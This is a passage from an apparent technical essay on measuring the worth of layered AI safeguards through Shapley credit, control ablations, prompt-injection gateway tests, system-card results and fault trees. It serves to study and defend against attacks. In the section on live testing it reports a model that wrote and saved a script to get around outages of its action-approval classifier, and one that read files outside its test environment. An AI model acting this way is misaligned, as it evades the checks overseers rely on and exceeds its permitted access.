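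The equal split also matches Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/*k* when *k* safeguards catch an attempt side by side. A safeguard's Shapley value is therefore the sum of its degrees of responsibility over all attempts. The two measures differ when safeguards act in sequence, because a backup that never acted has a degree of responsibility of zero.

| Credit rule | Rule | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total |
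|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First to stop (rule, A, B) | 800 | 180 | 10 | 990 |
| First to stop (B, A, rule) | 40 | 50 | 900 | 990 |
| Marginal contribution | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Probability of necessity | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Shapley value | 306⅔ | 341⅔ | 341⅔ | 990 |

The Shapley value ranks the reviewers above the rule, and marginal contribution does the reverse, by four to one. Both rankings are correct because the Shapley value divides credit for the attempts caught, while marginal contribution measures what would get through without each safeguard. The reviewers catch more attempts, so they get larger shares of the credit. But they tend to miss the same attempts, and only the rule catches 40 of those, so losing the rule would do more harm.

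The whole reversal comes from failures that both reviewers miss. If all three safeguards kept their own miss rates but missed independently, the marginal contributions would be 8 for the rule and 18 for each reviewer. A formula for independent devices in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives Shapley values of 296 for the rule and 351 for each reviewer, so the two measures would agree on the ranking. In the actual table, the rule's marginal contribution is five times what it would be under independence, but its Shapley value is less than 4% higher. The Shapley value is therefore a poor detector of common-cause failure. The overlap also makes a safeguard's accuracy on its own a poor predictor of its added value.

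Comparing the Shapley value with the log can still be useful. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that learn where to send each task. It compares the learned weights, which describe the system's preferences, with Shapley values, which describe what the components could contribute, and treats a disagreement between them as information. In the example, the rule's 800 entries in the log exceed its Shapley value by 493, which is the extra credit it gets from coming first.

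### The case for the Shapley value

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only credit rule that satisfies four axioms at once. The strength of this argument depends on how well each axiom suits safeguards.

Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total, which is 990 stopped attempts here. Marginal contribution fails this requirement because it leaves 930 of them uncredited. The requirement is essential for dividing a sum of money, but less obviously so for measuring importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to add up when the parts interact, as backups are designed to do.

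Under symmetry, two safeguards that add the same amount to every combination get the same credit. First-to-stop credit violates this whenever it gives A and B different amounts. Frye and colleagues think symmetry is sometimes wrong, because if one thing causes another, the cause may deserve the credit for both. For instance, if a developer had trained reviewer B to copy A's verdicts, A might deserve the credit for B's catches.

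Under nullity, a safeguard that adds nothing to any combination gets no credit. This rules out crediting each of the three safeguards with 330 regardless of what it catches. But the requirement is weak. *MinShap* (2026), which is about choosing variables for statistical models, points out that a variable can add nothing once all the others are present and still get a positive Shapley value, because it would have added something to a smaller set.

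The last axiom, linearity, implies that the credits for two batches of attempts sum to the credits for the combined batch, so monthly figures add up to the yearly one. It excludes dividing the 990 in proportion to how many attempts each safeguard catches in total. That method gives the rule 305 and each reviewer 343, almost the same as the Shapley value. But if the rule alone catches another 100 attempts, the proportional method gives the rule 59 more and each reviewer 21 more, although the reviewers missed all of them. The Shapley value gives all 100 to the rule. Ginsburgh and Zang object to proportional sharing among museums for the same reason.

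The uniqueness result needs all of the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that dropping any one of them allows other ways of dividing credit. Someone who rejects efficiency can justify using marginal contribution, since it satisfies the other three.

### Combinations that nobody deploys

Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why anyone should care about all the subsets, since most would make poor models. The objection has some force for safeguards too. Of the rule's 307 points, 267 come from the case where it is the only safeguard, and only 13 come from adding it to both reviewers, as in the system the developer runs.

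One reply is to average only over realistic orders. Frye and colleagues allow any set of weights on the orders and prove that the result satisfies efficiency, linearity and nullity. If the rule always comes first because it costs little to run, and the reviewers may come in either order, the rule gets 800 and each reviewer gets 95. Putting all the weight on one order gives first-to-stop credit again. Averaging over realistic orders answers the objection, but it gives up symmetry and makes the credits depend on the order again.

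A better reply, at least for safeguards, is that the imaginary combinations are only a way of doing the calculation. The equal split can be calculated from just the verdicts that the three safeguards actually gave on each attempt, as long as a safeguard's verdict doesn't depend on which others are running. This reply makes the equal split a convention for sharing credit, which can't be used to predict what happens when a safeguard is removed.

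Duplicate safeguards distort credit under this convention, as they distort degrees of responsibility, and a vendor could profit from that. If the developer adds reviewer C, an exact copy of B, leaks stay at 10, but B and C get 245 points each, or 490 together, compared with 342 for B alone. The rule's credit falls from 307 to 243 and A's from 342 to 257. The obvious remedy is to treat copies as a single safeguard, which is easy for exact copies but requires judgement for two models from the same company.

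### Removal, budgets and blame

Marginal contribution is the figure to use for removing one safeguard. To remove several, the developer needs to know how much leaks would rise if they were all removed together, or to recalculate after each removal. Ranking by Shapley value would lead the developer to remove the rule first, causing 40 extra leaks, when removing a reviewer would cause 10.

The Shapley value is well suited to dividing a fixed sum. If the three teams behind the safeguards share a bonus of $99,000, the rule's team gets about $30,700 and each reviewer's team about $34,200. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) uses a restricted variant to share security costs among firms that can pass risks such as data breaches to one another. This variant is easier to compute and needs only agreements between direct partners, but for some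 networks no such division exists. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces leaks the most, and neither version identifies where that is.

Blame usually concerns a failure that did happen. Suppose an engineer switches the rule off and an attempt leaks. Without the rule there are 50 leaks, and the rule would have stopped 40 of them, so the probability that it would have prevented this one is 80%. By comparison, the rule was necessary for only 4% of the successes. Tian and Pearl call the 80% figure the rule's probability of sufficiency, and it is also the probability that switching the rule off was necessary for the leak. They note that courts have often accepted responsibility when exposure more than doubles a risk, and here the risk of a leak is five times as high without the rule.

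Blame also depends on what the engineer knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected responsibility, given what they believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That one is fully responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An engineer who knew the figures in the table would expect switching off the rule to cause a leak in 4% of harmful attempts. One who believed the safeguards were independent and multiplied their miss rates would expect 0.8%. The second engineer therefore has a fifth as much blame as the first, unless blame is judged by what the engineer should have known, which Chockler and Halpern think may matter more in law.

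### False alarms and delay

None of the four credit rules counts what a safeguard costs. A safeguard is worth keeping if

*L* × *h* > *F* × *f* + *D*,

where *L* is its marginal contribution, *h* is the harm from one leak, *F* is the number of false alarms that would disappear with it, *f* is the cost of each, and *D* is the cost of running it and waiting for it. False alarms overlap just as catches do, so removing reviewer A gets rid of only the alarms that A alone would have raised.

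Because harmful attempts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can dominate this sum. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures for an AI classifier that approves or blocks actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of real traffic and misses 17% of the actions in which the agent really did overstep. Suppose reviewer A has the same 0.4% false-alarm rate and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The 1,000 harmful attempts then come with about 10 million harmless actions and 40,000 false alarms. If A alone raises all of these false alarms, the developer gets 4,000 of them for each of the 10 leaks that A prevents. Dividing by A's Shapley value instead would give only 117, which understates the false alarms per prevented leak by a factor of 34.

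Human approval also takes time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and business customers who let the classifier decide instead completed about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to switch, so some of the difference may come from other ways they differ from customers who didn't.

Frequent interruptions can also make the other safeguards worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a noisy filter sends hundreds of harmless actions to a human reviewer, the reviewer may start approving harmful ones that the filter also missed. Monotonicity then fails, and although every catch in the filter's log is real, its marginal contribution could be negative.

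## Switching a safeguard off in a test

Measuring a safeguard's marginal contribution requires results from a defence that the developer normally never runs, which is the current one minus that safeguard. Testers can build it for a control ablation, usually in a red-team exercise, a test in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A control ablation has five steps:

1. Collect a fixed set of harmful attempts, along with harmless actions for measuring false alarms.
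2. Run everything through the full defence and record each outcome. This is the control run.
3. Change one safeguard and nothing else.
4. Run the same attempts and actions again from the same starting state.
5. Compare the two runs attempt by attempt.

In the invented example, the control run has 10 leaks per 1,000 attempts and the run without reviewer A has 20.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on tests published with the model, corrects an error of this kind. The security company Gray Swan had tested models with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A default setting had changed, so some models in the "without" runs were still thinking. In an ablation, a safeguard looks useless if the switch doesn't work, so testers should check the logs to confirm that the safeguard was off. They should also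 repeat the control run, because any differences in outcome between two identical runs are noise.

### Three meanings of "off"

In the example, every safeguard checks every attempt and any one of them can stop it, so there is only one way to remove reviewer A. Many real defences send only doubtful cases to their most expensive stage, so testers who switch that stage off have to decide what happens to those cases.

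This decision can matter more than the stage itself. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, İpek Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Edip Gümüş study BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen the traffic between an AI model and its tools for prompt injections. Its documentation describes four stages. Pattern rules look for known signs of attack. A semantic stage scores how closely the text resembles known categories of attack. A calibration stage sets two thresholds for that score, and text that scores between them goes to the fourth stage, an arbitrator, which is a small neural classifier. The gateway is fail-closed, which means it blocks anything still in doubt at the end.

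The test set has 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. In the control run the gateway caught 10,084 of the 12,500 malicious prompts and wrongly blocked 520 harmless ones, exactly matching an earlier evaluation. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then tried four operations on the arbitrator, each of which researchers report under the name of ablation:

- Deletion switches the arbitrator off.
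- Constant substitution leaves it running but overwrites every verdict with the same answer.
- Repair corrects a fault in it.
- Transplant puts a stronger classifier in its place.

| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed, out of 25,000 |
|---|---:|
| Deletion, letting its prompts continue | 674 |
| Deletion, leaving its prompts in doubt | 135 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
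| Substitution of "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution of "harmless" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant | 16 |

All three deletions are sensible ways to switch the arbitrator off, but the largest number of changed decisions is 56 times the smallest. The largest, 674, came from letting all 7,453 prompts continue. A later check that is missing from the documentation blocked 6,767 of them, and 686 got through, including 12 that had also got through in the control run. In a conventional report, the arbitrator would get credit for stopping the other 674. But when the testers left the prompts in doubt, the fail-closed rule blocked most of them and only 135 decisions changed. The gateway's own fallback treats a missing verdict as "malicious", and with that setting only 12 decisions changed.

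Replacing the arbitrator's verdicts with a constant isolates their effect. When the arbitrator always returned "malicious", the gateway blocked the 12 prompts it had released in the control run. All 12 were attacks, so a constant did better than the classifier. When the arbitrator always returned "harmless", the gateway released another 140 prompts, again all attacks. The two constants therefore lead to different decisions on 152 prompts (12 + 140), the most that any set of verdicts could change.

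### Why a better arbitrator hardly helped

Let *B* be the set of inputs that reach a stage, and let *A* be the inputs in *B* that a "harmless" verdict would release. The later rules block everything in *B* but outside *A*, whatever the stage answers. Two limits follow:

- Changing the stage's verdicts can alter at most |*A*| decisions, where |*A*| is the number of inputs in *A*.
- Compared with always answering "malicious", even a perfect classifier can add no more correct decisions than there are harmless inputs in *A*.

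Both limits assume that the verdict on one input doesn't affect how the system handles later ones. For BARBICAN's arbitrator, *B* has 7,453 prompts and *A* has 152, none of them harmless, so even a perfect arbitrator could have done no better than always answering "malicious".

Routing is part of the reason. The earlier stages had already settled most of the harmless cases, and 96.8% of the prompts they passed on were malicious, so only 237 harmless prompts reached the arbitrator. Under the fail-closed rules, the gateway released a prompt the arbitrator called "harmless" only if it met further conditions, and none of the 237 did. In the control run, the arbitrator answered "harmless" 1,342 times, and the gateway still blocked 1,330 of those prompts.

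The gateway caught 41 fewer attacks after the repair, for the same reason. A wrong setting had garbled the arbitrator's input. Among the prompts it received, the arbitrator scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Correcting the setting raised this to about 79%, but the arbitrator also answered "harmless" about twice as often. The gateway therefore released 53 prompts instead of 12, and all of them were attacks.

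The testers used Prompt Guard 2, a publicly available classifier, for the transplant. It recognised 202 of the harmless prompts as harmless, but the gateway released none of them. In the semantic stage, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, catching more attacks with fewer false alarms. The semantic stage has more influence because its scores determine which prompts go to the arbitrator.

These counts come from one gateway and one test set, and the gateway's own research group generated 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. The gateway caught 31% of a separate set of 900 attacks, compared with 81% in the main test. The main test also only involved classifying prompts, and no agent carried out tasks. The explanation seems to apply more widely than the counts, because it follows from the routing and release rules. In a simulated defence made of public classifiers, about half the inputs reaching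 the arbitrator were malicious, and a "harmless" verdict could release 1,231 harmless ones. The arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions there than the better of the two constants, and deletion and substitution gave similar figures.

Deletion helps a developer decide whether to remove the arbitrator, provided the test handles its absence as the live system would. If the live system would use the existing fallback, removing the arbitrator would let BARBICAN catch 12 more attacks in this test and save the cost of running the classifier. For a developer deciding whether to buy a better arbitrator, the two substitutions are the useful test, and they show that a better one would not help until the release rules change.

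### What published ablations leave out

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined how researchers had evaluated 19 layered defences against prompt injection. In seven of the defences, as in BARBICAN, a later stage receives only inputs that an earlier stage classified as uncertain or suspicious. Five evaluations tried another model in one stage, but none of the 19 substituted a constant. None reported how much of the traffic reaching a later stage was malicious, and only one fully explained what happened to a deleted stage's inputs.

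SafeHarness, one of the seven, calls an AI model only after a pattern has matched, and it flags the input regardless of the model's output. The same stage also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may help in other ways. An ablation that removes the model and the patterns together would attribute the flags to both, although the patterns alone determine them.

The sample of 19 is not a systematic review, but the missing details would be easy to supply. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ask researchers to report which inputs reach a stage and which of them it can release, what "off" meant, and the results of both constant substitutions. They also built an automated check from these substitutions. In the simulation, they deliberately broke the release rules in 42 configurations, and the check detected the fault every time. A monitor of the classifier's accuracy missed all of these faults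 because the classifier was working. The monitor was better at finding faults in the classifier, so a developer would want both.

### One safeguard at a time or every combination

With *k* safeguards, removing each in turn takes *k* + 1 runs, including the control. These runs measure each safeguard's marginal contribution but not how the safeguards overlap. In the invented example, they don't show that removing both reviewers adds 190 leaks rather than 20.

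Testing every combination takes 2*ᵏ* runs, since each safeguard can be on or off. That is 8 runs for three safeguards and 1,024 for ten. With all 8 runs, testers can calculate how much the two reviewers overlap when the rule is on. Leaks are 200 with neither reviewer, 20 with either one, and 10 with both:

200 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 170.

These are the 170 attempts that the rule misses and both reviewers catch. If the reviewers' contributions added up, the result would be zero. Only one of the 19 evaluations in the survey tested every subset of safeguards. A compromise is to remove each safeguard alone and then each pair, which takes 56 runs for ten safeguards. This would reveal the overlap between A and B, but not an overlap among three safeguards, where a failure gets through only when all three are missing.

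Some studies add safeguards to an undefended system instead. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) builds four versions of a small test server. One has no defences, two have a single family of defences each, and the last combines both families with two extra controls. This design can show what each family does alone, but not what either adds to the other, because any difference between the last version and a single-family version could come from the extra controls.

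If every safeguard judges every attempt and its verdict doesn't depend on the others, parallel recording makes most of these runs unnecessary, because testers can calculate the leaks for all eight combinations from a single table of verdicts. The calculation fails when one safeguard changes what another receives. In BARBICAN, transplanting Prompt Guard 2 into the arbitration stage changed 16 decisions when the original semantic stage was in place. When Prompt Guard 2 was already in the semantic stage, the same transplant changed 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse.

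### Using the same attempts twice

Suppose that testers run 1,000 attempts against the full defence and a different 1,000 without reviewer A, and see 10 and 20 leaks. The usual test divides the difference in leak rates by its standard error:

*z* = (0.020 − 0.010) / √(2 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8,

where 0.015 is the leak rate in the two samples combined. The conventional threshold for significance is 1.96, so this result barely misses it, although leaks doubled.

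Now suppose that the testers use the same 1,000 attempts both times. Ten leak in both runs, 980 leak in neither, and ten leak only when A is off. If those ten changes were noise, each would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that all ten go the same way is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The leak counts are the same as before, but the evidence is much stronger because differences between the two batches of attempts can no longer explain the result.

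Pairing also makes experiments smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the leak rate from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 attempts in each of two separate samples. With pairs, they need about 800 attempts, each run twice, as long as removing A never prevents a leak that would have happened with A in place.

The McNemar test treats attempts as independent, which they often are not. If the ten changes in the example came from ten wordings of one attack, they would be closer to one observation than to ten. Many of BARBICAN's prompts were near-copies, and grouping the copies reduced 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups. The p-value for the effect of deleting one component, a memory of attack patterns, was 0.018 when the analysis counted prompts but 0.09 when it counted groups.

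The same attempt by an AI agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even when nothing has changed. Testers can therefore repeat each attempt several times with the safeguard on and several times with it off, then compare the success rates.

### When nothing leaks

The leak rate can be above zero even if a test finds no leaks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit on the leak rate with 95% confidence. A developer who wants to show that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 leaks needs about 30,000 attempts without a leak.

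The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, up to about 2.3% of those attacks could still succeed. This limit is optimistic because real attackers can choose attacks that the test left out.

The same formula applies to a safeguard that makes no difference in a paired test. Across 560 harmful actions, Yang's pack of cloud rules stopped nothing that the panel of three judges missed, but it could still stop up to about one extra attempt in 190.

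Small tests can be informative when they show how a failure happened. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an AI assistant in a business application on 25 tasks, with and without a group of safety layers. With the layers on, there were no unsafe actions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. With them off, the application's own permission checks stopped most violations, but the assistant twice changed the wrong record. Two differences in the same direction are not statistical evidence, since chance would produce them half the time. But the cause is clear, because the user had permission to make the change and the request was valid in form, so the application had no reason to block it. Asking the user to confirm the choice of record could have prevented both errors.

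### Results with and without safeguards in system cards

Anthropic publishes the largest set of such comparisons. Its September 2026 system card reports how often planted instructions controlled Claude Fable 5.1 with safeguards on and off. The safeguards include prompt-injection probes, which inspect the agent's tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, the "on" setting also includes the classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

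| Test | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with any success, off and on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the probes stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whichever attacking program the testers used. But their marginal contribution was 7 percentage points with the earlier attacker and 44 with the stronger one, so a developer cannot summarize the probes' effect in one number without describing the attacks. The stronger attacker had 200 tries in each scenario, and at least one succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios despite the probes. If a single success is enough to cause a disaster,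 the probes prevented disaster in only two scenarios that would otherwise have had one.

The computer-use result is weak evidence that the probes are useless there. Only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with the probes off, so the probes had almost nothing to stop. When counts are this small, a safeguard can even appear to do harm. In the earlier coding test, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate with thinking off rose from 0.15% without the probes to 0.20% with them. The difference is about four successes in 8,000 attempts, which is well within noise.

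The browser result is strong evidence that the safeguards work in combination. If the scenarios are treated as pairs, ten changed and all ten improved, which gives a probability of 0.002, as in the invented example. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the probes and how much from the action classifier. Customers also never encounter its baseline, because the product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes. A customer deciding whether to turn on the action classifier would need results from a run with the probes alone.

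When a safeguard was switched off in these tests, other classifiers stayed on, including one that detects cybersecurity topics and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier coding test, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic found that 9.77% of attacks on those requests succeeded, while none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic concludes that the switch to the older model explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and models that did better in this test, such as Sonnet 5.

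If that is right, a safeguard against misuse made prompt injection easier. The two groups of requests were not random samples, though. The classifier may have sent the requests with the most dangerous planted instructions to the other model and left Fable 5.1 with the easy ones. Another set of attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, 0.06% and 0.07%. Settling the question would take a test with the classifier off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

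The system card also compares results with and without the prompt that accompanies every conversation on Anthropic's consumer website, which includes safety instructions. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without the prompt and 99.53% with it, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about eleven. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Reporting both changes lets readers weigh the benefit against the added refusals. The prompt also contains other instructions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the safety instructions.

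VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. VentureBeat also reports a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on graphical interfaces, in which the chance of at least one successful attack within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Figures from the same test can be compared, but the fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1 does not measure how much the models improved, because the scenarios also changed.

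A single score for the protected system can hide a decline in the model if the safeguards improved, or a decline in the safeguards if the model improved. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives one score for robustness against attacks that OpenAI already knew. Reporting separate scores with and without safeguards doesn't guarantee a fair summary either. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula objects that Anthropic quietly reported a decline in protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline.

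### Testing without exposing real users

A developer could solve the problem of unrealistic tests by switching a safeguard off for a random half of live traffic, but every extra leak would be a real failure. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Each live attempt would run only once, either with reviewer A or without it, so detecting A's contribution would take about 2,300 harmful attempts in each half, or 46 million actions in total. The half without A would have about 23 extra leaks, and attackers who noticed that A was sometimes off could cause many more.

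The effects may also outlast the experiment. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found that a near-final version of Fable 5.1 had written a script during an outage of the classifier that approves its actions. The script was for getting around future outages, and the model saved it for reuse. If an agent did this during an ablation, turning the safeguard back on would not restore the original system.

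Simulations avoid most of this harm because the agent works with imitation data and tools, but they still need containment. When one of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5.1, a flaw in the partner's closed environment let the model read files outside it in one of thousands of trials. The partner considered the case borderline and fixed the flaw. Testers should therefore keep a simulation's containment separate from the safeguards they switch off.

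With parallel recording, a developer can estimate the rule's marginal contribution without causing any leaks, by leaving every safeguard on in the live system and counting the commands that only the rule stopped. The main drawback is the computing power needed for the additional verdicts, which the developer can reduce by recording them for a random sample of blocked commands.

Recorded verdicts show only what would have happened to the blocked command itself. The agent might have done something else after a different response. In Sohail and Haider's test, the assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks with the safety layers on but only 17 with them off, because the layers' error messages had helped it correct its mistakes. Nobody could have predicted this from a log of the full system's verdicts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş likewise sent all 25,000 prompts through the gateway again for every variation,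 since replaying stored results would have kept a stage's output fixed even when the change could affect it.

To find out what an agent would have done if a safeguard hadn't blocked it, a developer can copy the agent's state at the moment of the block into a simulation and let it continue there without the safeguard. The simulated tools have to fail when the real ones would. If a simulated database accepts an expired password, for instance, the test would count the login as a leak even though the real database would have refused it.

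## Swiss-cheese models and fault trees with numbers

A control ablation suits a system that testers can run thousands of times in a simulation. Engineers can't do that with a working nuclear reactor or a fuel depot, and switching off a safeguard there for a test can be dangerous. The test plan at Chernobyl required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system (Reason, 1990, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*). Engineers in these industries therefore map the ways their safeguards could fail, estimate the probability of each failure, and calculate what would happen if any one safeguard were missing.

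### Slices and holes

The Swiss-cheese model is the most popular one and contains no probabilities. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which presented the model to doctors, describes each safeguard as a slice of cheese and its weaknesses as holes. A hazard causes harm only when it passes through a hole in every slice. The holes open, close and move; for example, one opens in human review whenever the reviewer gets tired at the end of a shift.

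Reason gives two explanations for the holes. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually affect the safeguards only briefly. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, the badly configured DNS service was a latent condition. A decision to build two reviewers on the same underlying model is another example.

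The distinction is useful because people can find latent conditions before an accident, but nobody can predict the exact form of the next slip. To show how common latent conditions are, Reason cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. People were responsible for at least 92% of the 387 root causes, but operators initiated only about 8%. These proportions partly reflect how far back the investigators looked, since investigators tend to find more latent conditions the longer they investigate.

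*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) points out that in the Swiss-cheese model each failed safeguard is a but-for cause of the accident, because the accident would not have happened if any one of them had worked. In the invented example, all three misses were necessary for each of the 10 leaks, but only 60 of the 990 stopped attempts had a safeguard that was necessary to stop them. The model is therefore a good guide to investigating an accident, but it doesn't help divide the credit among safeguards when an accident is prevented. It also leaves out the size of the holes and whether holes in different slices tend to line up.

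### Critics of the cheese

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss-cheese model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who led Australia's air-safety investigators, suggested the cheese a few years later. The model became so widespread that most of the field's theorists have criticized it.

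Critics often complain that the model is static. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, two of the best known, argue that it treats an organisation as a set of separate parts and an accident as a line through them, when the causes of real accidents feed back into one another. Safeguard's *Pure reason* makes a similar criticism, that the model cannot represent the gradual erosion of a defence, though Reason did once draw a mouse nibbling at one of the layers. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics look only at the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignore earlier versions, including one from 1995 with arrows for feedback. Their reply is a better defence of Reason's work than of the 2000 drawing, which is the version people use.

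Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has proposed a rival model, calls the Swiss-cheese model a new version of a 1930s theory in which accidents happen like a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins convincingly replies that each falling domino is enough to topple the next, whereas when one slice of cheese fails, the next one normally holds. Leveson also objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Hopkins concedes that they often are not, but says this is not a flaw in the model.

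Other critics find the model too vague because it doesn't explain how to decide what counts as a slice or a hole. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) provides evidence for this from a survey of health professionals who regularly used the model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, only about half understood the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze think some vagueness is useful because it lets people from different professions discuss the same picture. Reason agreed that no experiment could refute the model and said that it was never meant to be scientific in that sense. That is a fair defence of a teaching aid, but measurement requires a more precisely defined model.

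### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry's numerical version is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It has four steps:

1. Estimate how many times a year an initiating event, such as a faulty gauge reading, will happen.
2. Multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when it is needed.
3. Multiply by the probability of any other conditions for harm, for example that spilled fuel ignites while people are nearby.
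4. Compare the result with the highest frequency the company is willing to tolerate, and improve the safeguards if it is too high.

Suppose a gauge misreads the level in a tank once in 10 years, operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. (These figures are invented.) The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

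This is the multiplication argument again, so the result depends on which safeguards the analyst is allowed to include. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote four conditions from the industry's safety standard, BS EN 61511:

- **Specificity:** the layer's purpose is to prevent or limit this particular hazardous event.
- **Independence:** it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer in the calculation.
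- **Dependability:** its design deals with both random failures and systematic ones, such as a software fault that recurs whenever the same conditions do.
- **Auditability:** people can regularly check that it works.

A layer also has to be independent of the event that started the failure. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) gives a cautious rule that if a person's mistake is the initiating event, the analyst should give no credit for the same person responding correctly to the alarm. By analogy, if an AI model writes a harmful command by mistake, a second copy of that model would get no credit for reviewing the command.

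Companies have not always respected these conditions. In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The authorities later asked companies running similar sites for LOPA studies. In one study, an operator read the tank's gauge and a colleague confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The study gave each person an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would err. Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at the same site are likely to make related errors, so the second should not get the same figure as the first. According to the 2009 guidance, checking often reduces risk less than people expect, partly because operators may be reluctant to check each other.

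Some studies also left out part of the layer. They counted an alarm as protection but described only the level detector and the alarm, not how anyone would respond or stop the flow of fuel. A developer leaves the same gap if it measures the accuracy of an AI monitor that pages an engineer but not whether the engineer answers in time and can stop the agent.

In the invented example, the two reviewers share about half of their misses, so they fail the independence condition. That overlap is also too large for the standard's exception, which tolerates a shared component if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layers. A strict analyst would credit only one reviewer and predict 0.2 × 0.1, or 20 leaks per 1,000 attempts. Multiplying all three miss rates predicts 2. The true figure is 10, which is half the strict estimate and five times the simple product.

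The pessimistic error is much better for deciding whether a system is safe enough, but it can seriously understate what a safeguard is worth. If the strict rule credits reviewer A, reviewer B appears to add nothing, even though removing B would double the leaks.

### A fault tree for the three safeguards

Fault trees avoid this choice between full credit and none because they can represent partly dependent safeguards. A fault tree starts from a failure, called the top event, and works back through its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees. In that study, American engineers estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear plants.

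Gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough. Chambers and Pearson give the example of an automatic system for controlling the level in a tank. The sensor fails 3.5 times per million hours, the logic unit 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Any of these failures disables the system, so the rates add up to 10 per million hours. An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, and if they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

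In the example, the top event is a leak:

- A harmful attempt leaks if all of these happen (AND):
  - *R*: the rule misses it.
  - Reviewer A misses it, through either of these (OR):
    - *C*: a cause that A shares with B
    - *a*: a separate cause
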